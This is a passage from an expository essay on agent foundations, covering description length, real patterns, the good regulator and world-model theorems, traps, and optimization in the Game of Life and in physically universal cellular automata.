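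If any model is allowed, any state can have the shortest description. A natural response is to count the model's length too, so that a goal tailored to one random-looking board needs a long description. The minimum description length principle in statistics uses this idea, choosing the model that minimizes the combined length of the model and the data described with it. This approach also resembles Yudkowsky and Altair's rule that a target counts only if its description is shorter than its score. But Shalizi's notebook entry *The Minimum Description Length Principle (MDL)* expresses doubts about the principle, partly because someone has to choose a code for the models. The choice of universal machine caused the same problem for universal intelligence.

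### Real patterns

Some philosophers think the world greatly constrains this choice. Daniel Dennett, whose view of goals is the basis of MEG, argued in "Real Patterns" (1991) that a pattern is real if it allows a description much shorter than a list of every detail. He wanted to show that beliefs and desires could be real in this sense.

James Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, extends the idea from minds to everything science studies. He proposes that "to be is to be a real pattern", and that a real pattern is one we need in order to make generalizations that successfully predict and explain. The gas laws use three variables to describe about 10²³ molecules fairly well. In Ladyman's view, someone who knew every molecule's position but didn't recognize pressure would be missing a feature of the world, not just a convenient way of talking.

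He requires more than compression. Scientists accept an object when several independent kinds of evidence point to it. Geologists, for instance, accepted tectonic plates after measurements of magnetism on the ocean floor supported what fossils and rocks had suggested. Temperature also appears in many contexts, so a change in it has many predictable effects. This makes it a better variable for a goal than one that compresses a single set of data.

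Ladyman also thinks that what exists depends on scale. The best laboratory vacuum contains more atoms per unit of volume than some gases astronomers study, so whether a region contains a gas depends on how large a region we consider. The number of tectonic plates depends on how one defines them, although everyone agrees on the major ones. A planet can count as a particle for some purposes, but the world limits which ones. Goals that refer to such things can therefore be objective without being perfectly precise.

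This account still depends on agents to some extent. Ladyman notes that agents use theories from within the world and can't include a complete description of themselves in those theories, which is why his earlier definition of real patterns, with Don Ross, refers to perspectives. This dependence is weaker than it would be if agents could choose any vocabulary they liked. What an agent can compress depends on its measurements and computing power, but given those, it can be wrong about whether a description predicts well.

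### Grue and rival vocabularies

The best-known obstacle to objective vocabularies comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green and first examined before some future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. "Green" seems simpler to us because our language has basic words for green and blue, so the definition of "grue" needs a date. In a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" is defined like "grue" with the colours exchanged, "green" is the word whose definition needs a date. So if simplicity means shortness in some language, we can't use it to choose the language.

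Lumpability can distinguish such groupings without comparing the lengths of words, and the result is the same whichever words the observer starts with. Suppose the state of the original cat includes the time of day, the door is open again, and group G consists of the kitchen before noon and the bedroom from noon on. In most hours, a cat in G stays in G with probability 0.8. But a cat in the kitchen in the last hour before noon will be in G at noon only if it moves to the bedroom, which has probability 0.2. Two states in G therefore have different chances of staying in G, so the grouping fails, while the ordinary grouping by room passes at every hour.

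An observer who has watched the cat only in the morning can't know this. The observations fit equally well with a world where the law for G is constant and the cat's behaviour in the two rooms changes at noon. Goodman's puzzle therefore remains a serious problem for detecting stable large-scale variables. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the world has them, since the actual laws can favour one grouping before anyone has the evidence to say which.

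However, the laws don't always determine which variables to use. Suppose that every second, two switches both stay as they are with probability 0.7, only the left one flips with probability 0.1, only the right one flips with probability 0.1, and both flip with probability 0.1. Each switch then changes with probability 0.2. Whether the two match also changes with probability 0.2, since it changes when exactly one of them flips. All three ways of grouping the four states into pairs are lumpable. We can describe the system completely by the left and right switches, or by the left switch and whether the two match, and the probabilities have the same form in both descriptions.

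Such ties are often harmless. Every target in one of these vocabularies has an exact translation in the other, just as physicists can describe an ideal gas by pressure and volume or by temperature and entropy. But the translation can be longer than the original. "The right switch is down" becomes "the left switch is up and the switches differ, or the left switch is down and they match", so a rule that only counts targets with short descriptions could still give different results in the two vocabularies.

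Locality may give us a reason to prefer "left" and "right", as it did with the Cartesian frames for two switches, but the two-switch law itself contains no distances.

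## Variety and recoverability: when a world rewards modelling over fixed responses

A ball released in a valley reaches the bottom from almost any starting point, but only because of the shape of that valley. Vanessa Kosoy, a theorist of learning and agency, objects to Flint's definition on these grounds. Kosoy sees agency as optimization plus learning. On this view, an agent can steer any world in a class without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without that requirement, bacteria and runaway global warming fall into the same category as planners. A policy's environment class is the set of possible worlds in which we test it, and whether anything like an agent is needed depends on what the class contains.

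Suppose a board has seven switches and a lever, and the goal is to leave all the switches down. In world A, pulling the lever left lowers all seven and pulling it right raises them. In world B, the directions are reversed. The last pull decides the result, so a fixed sequence of pulls works in only one of the two worlds. Someone who pulls once, looks, and pulls the other way if necessary succeeds in both. If the wrong pull did nothing, the worlds would still differ, but looking would be unnecessary because pulling left and then right would lower the switches in both.

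Altair gives another example in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*. In every maze without loops, the rule "stay against the left wall" leads to the exit, because it takes the walker down every passage and back. There are infinitely many such mazes, and none requires a map. If we add a passage that circles a free-standing pillar, someone who starts with a hand on the pillar will walk around it forever.

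A class can also be too varied. If it contains every possible function with equal weight, no search method beats any other on average. Modelling is useful only when the best action differs between worlds and the worlds are regular enough for observations to help identify it.

### Does agent-like behaviour require an agent inside?

Scott Garrabrant's version of the agent structure problem is whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Agent-like behaviour here means successfully steering many different worlds. Altair's working hypothesis is that the architecture consists of the model, values and planning in Dovetail's description of an agent, with a model that starts out ignorant and learns from observations.

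Altair proposes to run every policy in some large collection in every environment of a class, discard the policies that perform badly, and ask what the rest have in common. The difficulty is that for every successful policy, an enormous look-up table like the one in the first section does exactly the same thing for a given number of steps. The table lists an action for every possible sequence of observations and uses no model or planning.

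But with one yes-or-no observation per step, a table for 20 steps needs about two million rows, and a table for 100 steps needs about 2.5 × 10³⁰. Altair therefore limits the length of a policy's description. A short policy that performs as well as the table must have compressed it somehow, and the hope is that it does so by using a model and a planner. The limit must be high enough to allow at least one real agent, since a ten-line program is limited in what it can do. Another way to exclude a table is to enlarge the environment class until the table lacks a row it needs.

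Altair would like to prove a theorem that uses a policy's length, running time and performance to set a lower bound on its amount of agent structure. This isn't yet a conjecture, because nobody has defined "amount of agent structure", and Altair would find a disproof just as exciting. The wall-follower already limits what such a theorem could claim, because it is very short and never fails in its environment class. Excluding it would take a more demanding class of environments, not a bound on length.

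### How many responses a regulator needs

W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety sets a minimum on the number of different responses a policy needs to limit outcomes to a given number. Suppose a regulator responds to a disturbance, and the disturbance and response together determine the outcome. Suppose also that different disturbances lead to different outcomes when the response is the same. If there are 8 possible disturbances and 2 responses, the regulator has to use one of the responses for at least 4 disturbances, which lead to at least 4 different outcomes. So it can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below 8/2 = 4. To get the same outcome every time, it needs at least 8 responses.

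If the disturbances are equally likely, 3 bits of disturbance and 1 bit of response leave at least 2 bits of uncertainty about the outcome. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem gives the same limit when no action reduces entropy by itself, because a controller's information about a system can't exceed the entropy of the controller's states.

The law doesn't apply to the ball in the valley, because friction and gravity bring balls from different starting points to the same place without any response. A regulator needs variety only to deal with the differences that its surroundings don't remove.

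Conant and Ashby made a much stronger claim in the title of their 1970 paper, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *General agents contain world models* that Conant and Ashby's theorem doesn't establish this. It shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that minimizes the entropy of the outcome must have a deterministic policy.

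The reason is that tossing a coin between different outcomes only adds uncertainty. Suppose a caretaker always gets the room to 20 degrees in cold weather, which occurs on 80% of days. On the other days, she tosses a coin between one setting that gives 20 degrees and another that gives 25. The room is then at 20 degrees on 90% of days, so the entropy of its temperature is 0.47 bits. If she always chose the first setting, the entropy would be zero.

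Conant and Ashby interpret such a policy as a model because it assigns a response to each state of the system. Richens and colleagues point out that the policy could assign the same response to every state. For example, if leaving the heater on produced 20 degrees in all weather, the policy of always leaving it on would count as a model of the weather.

### Recovering a world model from a policy

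Richens and colleagues prove a theorem that uses "model" in a more demanding sense, to mean an approximation of the probabilities with which actions change the world. Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probability P of moving from state s to state s′ after action a depends only on s and a, and doesn't change over time. The environment is also "communicating", which means that the agent can get from any state to any other through some finite sequence of actions. The agent sees the complete state and doesn't act randomly.

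The simplest goals are to bring about some state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. A composite goal is a sequence of these goals or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent has a maximum goal depth n and a failure rate δ. For every goal of depth n or less, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest that any policy could achieve.

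The theorem states that, for n greater than 1, the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

The proof gives a procedure for extracting the estimate. Suppose pressing a sticky switch lowers it with probability 0.3 and otherwise leaves it up. An observer who doesn't know this probability can set goals for the agent and watch its first action.

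1. The observer sets a goal that the agent can achieve in two ways. It can start by pressing the switch, and then the switch must go down at most k times in ten further attempts. Or it can start by waiting, and then the switch must go down more than k times in ten attempts. The agent raises the switch again after each success.
2. The observer repeats this with k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. An optimal agent always chooses the more probable alternative. "More than 2" has probability 0.62 and "at most 3" has probability 0.65, so the agent changes its first action when k reaches 3.
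3. The observer divides 3 by the ten attempts and gets 0.3.

Each attempt involves two subgoals, and the first action adds one more, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. The formula then allows an error of about 0.14. With δ = 0.5, the agent may choose an alternative that is only half as probable as the other. It could change its first action when k is 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate lies between 0.2 and 0.4.

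Accurate recovery is possible despite a high failure rate if the agent can handle deep enough goals. A thousand attempts with an optimal agent reduce the error to at most 0.015. An agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate gives the same bound with ten thousand attempts. Rare events are harder because a small absolute error can be large compared with the probability itself. At depth 21, the estimate recovered from an optimal agent could be off by 0.01 for a transition with probability 0.001.

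It is hard to define a model usefully without this tolerance for error. *World model*, a short entry on agent foundations, points out that an agent typically can't hold a perfect copy of its world, so a definition needs a parameter for how wrong the model may be.

The theorem doesn't cover agents whose goals concern only the next state, and Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy need not reveal anything about the probabilities. To get the switch down on the next try, an agent only needs to know that pressing works better than kicking. A world with only immediate goals therefore doesn't require a model in this sense.

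Richens and colleagues ran their experiments in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on increasingly long records of random behaviour. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. But the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly as 1/√n, where n was the goal depth at which the agent still did well on average.

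### What the theorem leaves open

The extraction procedure uses only the policy, so it also works on a look-up table with a row for every goal and history. Someone could calculate the transition probabilities from such a table, but nothing in it plans. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it. So their theorem doesn't solve the agent structure problem, but it does show that an agent competent at many goals must carry information about how its world works.

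The theorem is also about many goals in one world, whereas Kosoy's objection is about many worlds. According to Richens and colleagues, an earlier result by Richens and Everitt shows that agents that adapt to changes in their environment need a causal model. Adapting to such changes takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing many goals in one world. For example, if two lamps always light together, an agent can pursue any goal about them without knowing which one causes the other to light, but it needs to know this once someone cuts the wire between them.

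Most real agents see only part of the state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to such agents and to policies that choose at random, and shows that it also holds for somewhat less general agents. But if every state looks the same to the agent, the best policies don't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody can recover the probabilities from those policies. For example, an agent that never sees whether the sticky switch went down can't use the switch's chance of going down to decide what to do next.

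In 2025, Virgo and colleagues published a new version of the good regulator theorem. They showed that an observer can interpret any system that succeeds at a regulation task as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. This result covers many more systems than the theorem of Richens and colleagues, but the beliefs may be trivial. The two results are compatible because a thermostat can have beliefs in Virgo's sense even though an observer could learn hardly anything about the house from its policy.

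### When memory is worth having

An agent that can't see the whole state may be able to infer the rest from what it saw earlier. Remembering earlier observations helps only if they carry information about later ones. In 2017, Boyd, Mandal and Crutchfield found that a device that draws work from a sequence of bits needs memory to make the best use of a correlated input, but not of an uncorrelated one.

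A sequence of bits can be a source of work because Landauer's erasure can run in reverse. An ideal device gains kT ln 2 of work by letting a known bit become random. Suppose each bit is independently 0 with probability 0.9. Its entropy is 0.47 bits, so the device can gain up to 0.53 × kT ln 2 from each bit by treating them all alike. Remembering the previous bits wouldn't help, because the next bit is independent of them.

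Now suppose the bits alternate between 0 and 1, but the first is equally likely to be either. A device without memory can predict each bit no better than chance, so it gains nothing. A device that remembers one bit can predict every later bit and gain up to kT ln 2 from each. Memory is useful here because the bits follow a pattern in time, and one bit of memory is enough because the pattern is so simple.

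### Kitchens that do the remembering

The memory can be outside the agent. Agre and Horswill, in *Lifeworld Analysis* (1997), study how people arrange their surroundings so that simple policies work. They use "lifeworld" to mean an environment together with the customs and regularities that agents maintain in it. A shopper doesn't need to remember where a particular grocery store keeps its butter, because stores keep it in a dairy section that is visible from a distance. Hospital staff can't see germs, so they sterilize instruments after every use and keep them wrapped until the next.

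Their main example is Toast, a program that simulates a short-order cook. In one run, it made an omelette, two pancakes and a slice of toast, set the table and cleaned up. At each step, it chooses a material that is already cooking and looks up the action that will advance that material to the next stage. If the tools it needs are clean, it performs the action. Otherwise, it cleans one of them. It has no stored plan and no internal memory of what it has done.

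Agre and Horswill prove that policies of this kind succeed in idealized kitchens, and they identify the features that make this possible:

- Materials go through their stages in a fixed order. An egg is fresh, then broken, beaten and cooked, and at each stage only one action will change it, so there is nothing to plan.
- Tools are resettable. The cook can return a dirty fork to its clean state without affecting anything else, so using it for one dish doesn't restrict the next.
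- The kitchen separates into objects that mostly don't affect one another, so the cook can alternate between an egg and a slice of toast without working out how the two tasks might interfere.
- The positions of things record the state of the task. In one version, an egg on the counter or in the pan is in use and an egg in the refrigerator is not.

Resetting a fork is a many-to-one operation, like erasing a bit, so this convenience depends on having somewhere to put entropy.

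Toast is consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, because it has a short list of goals and its table of actions is itself a small model of what happens to eggs and bread. If someone put the used eggs back in the refrigerator, the version of Toast that relies on position would lose track of them. Agre and Horswill don't claim that people could live entirely by such rules. They note that people improvise when customs fail, for instance by prying open a lid with a spoon handle. Doing this requires knowing more about spoons than their usual place and purpose.

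The example does show that physics alone doesn't determine how much modelling a world requires, since agents make their surroundings more predictable by putting things back. Someone also had to find out that this arrangement works. A simple policy may succeed because someone else did the modelling earlier, as the thermostat's designer did.

### Traps

In the world with the lever, an agent that pulls the wrong way can pull it back. Suppose instead that an agent stands in a hallway with two doors, each of which locks permanently behind whoever enters. One leads to a room where the agent earns a point every day, and the other leads to an empty room. The good room is on the left in one world and on the right in the other, and nothing in the hallway indicates which world the agent is in.

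A policy that goes left with probability q earns, on average, a fraction q of the available points in the first world and at most 1 − q in the second. So in at least one of the worlds it averages no more than half the available points, however long it runs and however much it learns after the door has closed. The empty room is a trap, a set of states that the agent can't leave and where it does worse than it could have elsewhere.

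If the doors don't lock, an agent that picks the wrong room might lose two days before it reaches the right one. Over a thousand days, it gets at least 99.8% of the points in either world. Guarantees about learning are commonly of this kind. The learner's average performance approaches that of someone who knew the world from the start, because the points lost while learning become a negligible share of the total over a long life. In a trap, the agent can keep losing points for the rest of its life, so such guarantees usually assume recoverability, as in the class of environments where Leike and Hutter say a patient agent can do well.

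Assuming that an environment is communicating also rules out traps. The extraction procedure relies on this assumption because the agent has to return to the same state for every attempt. If pressing the sticky switch broke it, the agent would get only one attempt, and its choice between "at most 0" and "more than 0" would reveal only whether the probability of success was above or below one half.

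Reachability can fail even when every action can be undone. Agre and Horswill describe two switches where the only action flips both. Repeating the action always undoes it, but someone who starts with both switches up can never get just one down.

A model can be very valuable in a world with traps, but the agent must have it before acting. Richens and colleagues note that an agent might have to succeed at a new task without repeated attempts because failure could kill it. Its knowledge must then come from a source other than trying the fatal action, such as inheritance, the experience of others, or experiments with safer things that follow the same laws. This requires the regularity described in earlier sections, since a safe experiment can teach the agent about a dangerous action only if the two are alike in some way.

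Agents can also remove traps from one another's surroundings. Agre and Horswill mention that adults keep roach spray in a locked cupboard and that people add a strong smell to natural gas to make leaks noticeable. Keeping spares has a similar effect. No action will restore a burnt egg, but Toast's goal is to cook some egg, not a particular one, so it can start again as long as there are eggs left.

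### Why learning needs things to recur

Learners also need to meet similar situations more than once. List and Pivato (2019), in *Dynamic and stochastic systems as a framework for metaphysics*, consider an observer who sees only one history of the world. The observer can test the claim that state x at time 5 leads to state y at time 6 only once, but can test the claim that x at any time leads to y at the next whenever x occurs, and can use it to predict what will happen next. This works only if the laws are the same at different times. List and Pivato name symmetries of this kind, along with ergodicity, as prerequisites for scientific inference.

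But an isolated ergodic world can't stay in a small target set, so ergodicity seems to both help learning and prevent lasting success. The conflict is less serious than it looks, because a learner only needs to be able to return to the situations it acts in, not to the complete state of the world. In the world with unlocked doors, an agent that picks one of the two rooms at random each day spends half its time in each, but an agent that has found the good room can stay there.

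A learner must be able to restore its surroundings without also resetting its memory. If going back to the hallway erased what the agent had seen behind the first door, it would face the same choice with no more information than before. An isolated world can contain both restorable surroundings and a lasting record for as long as some part of it can still absorb entropy.

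## Toy universes that have some of the patterns and lack others

The conditions described so far occur together in our universe, which makes it hard to see what each one contributes. In an artificial universe, we can include some and leave out others. Most of the universes studied for this purpose are cellular automata, which are grids where every cell updates by the same rule, based only on the cells near it.

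### The Game of Life

The best-known cellular automaton is John Conway's Game of Life, which Dennett used to illustrate real patterns. Every cell is on or off and has eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones. At each step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on, and otherwise turns off. A cell that is off turns on if exactly three of its neighbours are on.

A two-by-two block of "on" cells in empty space never changes, because each of its cells has three "on" neighbours and no cell outside it has more than two. If someone turns off one corner, the other three cells survive with two "on" neighbours each, and the missing corner has three, so the block is restored after one step. But an extra "on" cell next to the block disrupts it.

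This repair shows that Life isn't reversible, since the whole block and all four damaged versions lead to the same board. Some boards have no predecessor, so they can occur only as starting positions. *Cultivating the Garden of Eden* (Beer, 2023) studies these boards.

Another common pattern is the glider, a group of five cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. According to Gardner (1970), Conway conjectured that no finite pattern could grow forever, and offered $50 for a proof or disproof. A "gun", which keeps producing gliders, disproves it. Gliders can also carry signals between logic gates, so one can build a computer in Life.

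### Can a small pattern control a large world?

In *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, Flint (2021) imagines a board of 10³⁰ by 10³⁰ cells. We choose the starting state of a 10²⁰ by 10²⁰ square in one corner, and the other cells start in random states. Flint asks whether we can choose the square so that the whole board looks like a giant smiley face after 10⁶⁰ steps. We control only one cell in 10²⁰, and we have to choose before seeing the rest.

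No pattern can do this in all surroundings. The opposite corner might contain a copy of the pattern, rotated by 180 degrees, with nothing in between. Life preserves that symmetry, and a smiley face doesn't have it. The surroundings might also contain a machine built to draw a frowning face. Flint therefore requires success in 99% of random surroundings, although in his appendix he requires only 1%. He also accepts a board that is close to a simple target, because some boards have no predecessor and there are far more possible boards than ways to set the corner.

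Even so, random surroundings are a serious problem in Life, where most machines stop working if a single stray cell touches them. Machines also can't detect an approaching glider before it arrives, because no signal crosses empty space diagonally faster than a glider. One commenter on *Agency in Conway's Game of Life* concluded that a machine couldn't react in time to build something in the glider's path.

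The random surroundings soon settle into what Life enthusiasts call ash, a scattering of small patterns that stay still or repeat. They are unlikely to contain rival machines. A given pattern of n cells appears at a given place with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so a random board of 10⁶⁰ cells should contain any particular pattern of up to about 199 cells. That is roughly a 14-by-14 square, probably far too small for a machine that can plan. The remaining difficulty is clearing away ash without making more of it, which nobody knew how to do when Flint wrote. About a year later, the Life expert Dave Greene reported that a clearing mechanism was still unproven but looked much more likely to exist.

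The problem is much easier without ash. The post *Building arbitrary Life patterns in 15 gliders* explains how fifteen gliders in an otherwise empty universe can produce any pattern that can be built in Life, leaving no debris. The gliders' starting positions contain all the information about what to build.

Random surroundings settle down only because Life's law merges states. On a finite board with a reversible law, we can prove by counting that the answer to Flint's question is no. For any fixed pattern in the corner, each of the roughly 2 to the power of 10⁶⁰ possible surroundings would lead to a different final board. If at most 1% of the cells may be wrong, only about 2 to the power of 0.08 × 10⁶⁰ final boards are close enough to the smiley face, so every corner pattern fails in nearly all surroundings. As with the three reversible switches, success requires surroundings that start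 with low entropy.

Flint's "AI hypothesis" is that any pattern that can impose a simple, arbitrary shape on a much larger region does so through something like perception, thought and action. Several commenters disagreed. One argued that ash is much the same everywhere, so a designer who finds a reliable way to clear it can build a starting pattern that repeats that method across the board. Another objected that the designer knows the rules and the distribution of starting states in advance, whereas an AI would have to learn them. These are good objections, and they resemble Kosoy's complaint about definitions that leave out learning. Controlling a large region may take no more intelligence than solving a maze by following its walls.

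### Optimizers and survivors in Life

Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar used Life in 2021 to make Flint's earlier definition of an optimizing system more precise. Life has no built-in boundary between an agent and its environment, so they treat both as patterns of cells. They put a pattern p into some surroundings c and let the rules run. The pattern is robust for a target set P within a class of surroundings C if the board reaches P for every c in C. The basin of p for this target is the largest such class. The starting state can include disturbances, such as a glider that will hit the pattern a thousand steps later, so no one has to intervene from outside.

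Their best example is the eater, a small pattern that destroys gliders arriving along a suitable path and then returns to its original shape. Its target is a board that contains only the eater. They compare the eater to a ball in a valley. A glider is more like a satellite, because it doesn't return to its old course after a collision. They compare the block to a bottle cap and don't count it as an optimizing system, though this is less clear-cut because a block can replace a missing corner.

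Krakovna and Kumar first counted the empty board as an optimizing system too, because one or two stray cells on it die out. They later withdrew the example because a stray cell also dies out when it is far from a block, a glider or anything else, so by that standard every finite pattern would be an optimizing system. One reader suggested separating the cases by causal independence. If a cell dies before anything from the block could reach it, the block did not help remove it.

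Krakovna and Kumar also call a pattern retargetable if small changes to it produce patterns that are robust for different targets in the same class of surroundings. For example, rotating a glider gun sends its gliders into a different quarter of the board, and changing the input of a computer built in Life changes its output. They suspect that retargetability conflicts with robustness, because the surroundings might make the same small change by accident. They leave open how to measure the size of a change, a target or a class of surroundings, so the problem of choosing a measure arises even in a world whose rules we know completely.

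In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014), the cognitive scientist Randall Beer divides all the possible disturbances to a glider into those that destroy it and those after which a glider remains. A glider has 16 possible configurations, since it has two shapes, each in four orientations and two mirror images. The survivable disturbances fall into six classes, according to which configuration follows which. Some make the glider change direction.

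Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, later counted the surroundings that a glider can survive. They used a window of 78 cells, large enough to determine whether there will still be a glider one step later. About 1.44 × 10¹⁷ settings of the window have a glider in the middle, and about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ of these lead to another glider. A glider in random surroundings therefore has about one chance in 786 of lasting one step.

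The glider's boundary moves with it, and its cells are constantly replaced. Beer and colleagues note that even this boundary depends partly on the observer. They count a glider as destroyed if anything disrupts its organization, but someone who accepted a glider that fell apart and immediately re-formed would count fewer as destroyed. The glider also has no access to the outermost cells in the window, although these help determine whether it survives.

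### Worlds in which any transformation is possible

Flint asks whether a small region can control a large one. Janzing (2010), in *Is there a physically universal cellular automaton or Hamiltonian?*, asks nearly the reverse: whether we can do anything we like to a small region by preparing the rest of the world. He calls a reversible automaton physically universal if, for every finite region and every one-to-one transformation π of its states, there are a setting of all the other cells and a time t such that

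region in state c at time 0 → region in state π(c) at time t, for every c.

The same setting must work for every c, so the machinery outside can't depend on advance knowledge of what is inside. A region can also undergo a many-to-one transformation, because a one-to-one transformation of a larger region around it can move the unwanted information out.

Being able to put a region into any desired state isn't enough. Imagine a world in which everything moves one cell to the right at each step. We can put any pattern into a region by placing a copy to its left and waiting. But we can't turn every 0 in the region into a 1 and every 1 into a 0, because nothing in this world interacts.

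Being able to build a computer isn't enough for physical universality either. Life fails because a lone "on" cell in the middle of the region vanishes at the first step, before anything outside could detect it. Norman Margolus's billiard-ball automaton is reversible and can run any computation, but it allows impenetrable walls. *A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton* (Schaeffer 2014) explains that such walls rule out physical universality in two ways. No machine outside a walled box can find out what is in it, so no machine can perform a transformation that depends on the contents. Nothing can move or destroy a wall, so a region that contains one can never reach a state without it.

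Schaeffer constructed the first automaton proved to be physically universal. Each cell either contains a particle or is empty. The rule divides the grid into two-by-two blocks and swaps the contents of diagonally opposite corners, except that a block with exactly three particles stays as it is. The division into blocks shifts diagonally between steps, so a lone particle keeps moving in a straight diagonal line. When three particles meet in a block, two of them are in opposite corners, where a swap would make no visible difference. The third turns back instead of crossing the block, but it would continue if only one of the others were present, so the collision acts as a simple logic gate.

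The rule is reversible and conserves particles. Schaeffer proves that it also allows no traps, because any finite group of particles in otherwise empty space eventually separates into four clouds that move away in the four diagonal directions. To transform a square region, we put all the machinery in place at the start and let the automaton run.

1. The particles in the square escape. From a 10-by-10 square they can leave at exactly 100 places, so the presence or absence of a particle at each place preserves all 100 bits of the original contents.
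2. Other particles, positioned in advance, meet the escaping ones and arrange this information into a column of bits.
3. A circuit made of collisions simulates the automaton backwards to work out what was in the square. It then calculates the desired result, and simulates backwards again to find which incoming particles would produce that result.
4. The machinery sends those particles towards the square. They collide there and leave the desired pattern at the chosen time.

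*A One-Dimensional Physically Universal Cellular Automaton* (2015) gives a physically universal cellular automaton on a line, and Schaeffer's *A Physically Universal Quantum Cellular Automaton* (2015) gives a quantum one.

In a blog post about the result, with the same title as the first paper, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson values physical universality because a world could contain powerful computers that can't learn about their surroundings or protect themselves from them. But Schaeffer's machinery isn't well protected either, since even the slightest noise ruins it. A finite number of particles also can't compute forever, because they all eventually fly apart.

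### Why nothing can last

Janzing proves that in a physically universal world, no finite machine can put a region into a chosen state and keep it there forever regardless of what is outside. Suppose a machine did this to a box from step 100 on. Physical universality means that some setting of the other cells would make the machine and box swap contents with a region of the same shape more than 100 cells away. The swap would take more than 100 steps, because information travels at most one cell per step. But from step 100 on, the box stays in the same state whatever the distant region contained, so the swap can't happen.

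Easy control also makes isolation difficult. Suppose five specially set cells were enough to make a 100-cell region swap contents with its neighbour. In completely random surroundings, those five cells would have the right setting by accident once in 2⁵ = 32 times, and random contents would then replace whatever was in the region. By Janzing's bound, the region's entropy would afterwards be at least 100/32, or about 3 bits. If the swap needed 50 specially set cells, the bound would be only about 10⁻¹³ bits.

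Keeping something in order can therefore take a lot of resources. Janzing and Wocjan (2018) measure the resources an operation needs by the size of the surrounding region that someone must prepare. Janzing's earlier paper shows that if an automaton mixes its states thoroughly enough, returning a region of b bits to the same state k times requires fixing, on average, at least kb bits of the world in advance. He calls the physical relevance of this result speculative, because he doesn't know whether physical universality implies that kind of mixing.

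### Moving the line between controller and system

Theories of control usually put the controller outside the system, as Touchette and Lloyd's theorem does. But a laser that controls an ion is also a physical object. If a computer controls the laser, something else controls the computer, and so on, the series of controllers never ends. Janzing wants a theory in which the controller is the same kind of thing as the system it controls.

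In a physically universal cellular automaton, we can treat any finite region as the system and everything outside it as the controller. If the system is an ion, the controller includes the laser that acts on it. We can also treat the ion and the laser together as the system, and some setting of the remaining cells will control both. The same law describes both sides of the line, and having a laser differs from not having one only in the state of some cells. Janzing compares this to quantum measurement, where physicists can include the measuring instrument in the system they describe without making the description inconsistent.

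Locality alone doesn't solve the boundary problem. Schaeffer's automaton is as local as Life, but its law doesn't determine which region is the controller. That depends on the current arrangement of the cells, and the roles can later reverse.

Being able to move the line doesn't explain what prepares the controller. The definition requires only that a suitable setting exists. To explain how the world could reach that setting, we need a larger region that has already been prepared, then a still larger one to prepare that region, and so on. Janzing suggests a starting state in which half the grid is empty and the other half is random, like a cold region next to a hot one. Interesting structures could then form at the border. If every cell started at random, a reversible law would keep them all random forever.

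In practice, controllers also rarely have access to every cell around a system. *Simple negative result for physically universal controllers with macroscopic interface* (2018) gives a negative result for controllers that people operate through large-scale variables.

### Five worlds compared

The table compares these two automata with our universe and two simpler worlds. In one, each step applies a new, randomly chosen function to the whole state. The other is an isolated gas at equilibrium. "Variety" means that situations call for different responses and that observation helps to tell them apart. A dagger (†) marks a judgment.

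| | Random function at each step | Gas at equilibrium | Life | Schaeffer's automaton | Our universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Regularity** | No: the law is new each time | Yes: fixed, local laws | Yes: one local rule | Yes: one local rule | Yes: local, symmetric laws |
| **Dissipation** | States merge, but on no fixed target | No: entropy is already at its maximum | Yes: the law merges states | Only if there is empty space for particles to escape into | Yes, while entropy is below its maximum |
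| **Records** | No: the next state is random whatever the present one is | No: a mark is as likely to come before an event as after it | Some†: debris stays, but different events can leave the same debris | Temporary: no finite machine can protect one forever | Yes: many things settle slowly |
| **Boundaries** | No: every part can affect every other | Hardly†: regions have edges, but nothing keeps them distinct | Yes, but fragile†: most surroundings destroy a glider | Temporary†: a prepared outside can break up any region | Yes, though often fuzzy† |
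| **Separable causes** | Hardly†: we can change one part, but the effect never repeats | Yes†: we can move one molecule and leave the laws alone | Yes: we can change one cell and leave the rule alone | Yes: we can change one cell and leave the rule alone | Mostly†: mechanisms often work independently |
| **Large-scale variables** | None useful: no grouping predicts anything | Yes, but constant: energy, volume, number of molecules | Some†: for example, the density of gliders | Few†: the number of particles is conserved | Yes: for example, temperature |
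| **Variety** | No: observation never helps | No†: every large region looks alike | At first†: random regions soon become similar ash | Yes†: particles can form many kinds of machine | Yes†: situations differ and often recur |

Beer's *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis* gives some support to the entry for large-scale variables in Life. It tracks the density of gliders from random starting states and explains it by how often gliders form, persist and break up. This is a statistical law about gliders, like the laws about the pressure of a gas, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent could use the density to plan.

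Regularity and dissipation can each occur without the other. The gas has fixed laws but nowhere for entropy to go. A world of 1,024 states that follows a new random function at each step merges states quickly. Only about 647 states are possible after the first step, and after roughly 2,000 steps every starting state has led to the same one. But that shared state keeps jumping to a new random place. Merging trajectories is therefore not enough for optimization, which also needs a target that stays fixed.

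Large-scale variables can exist without anything to steer. The energy of an isolated gas works very well for prediction because it never changes, which also makes it useless as a goal. Separable causes can also exist without lasting boundaries. In Schaeffer's automaton, we can trace the effect of every particle but can't build a permanent wall.

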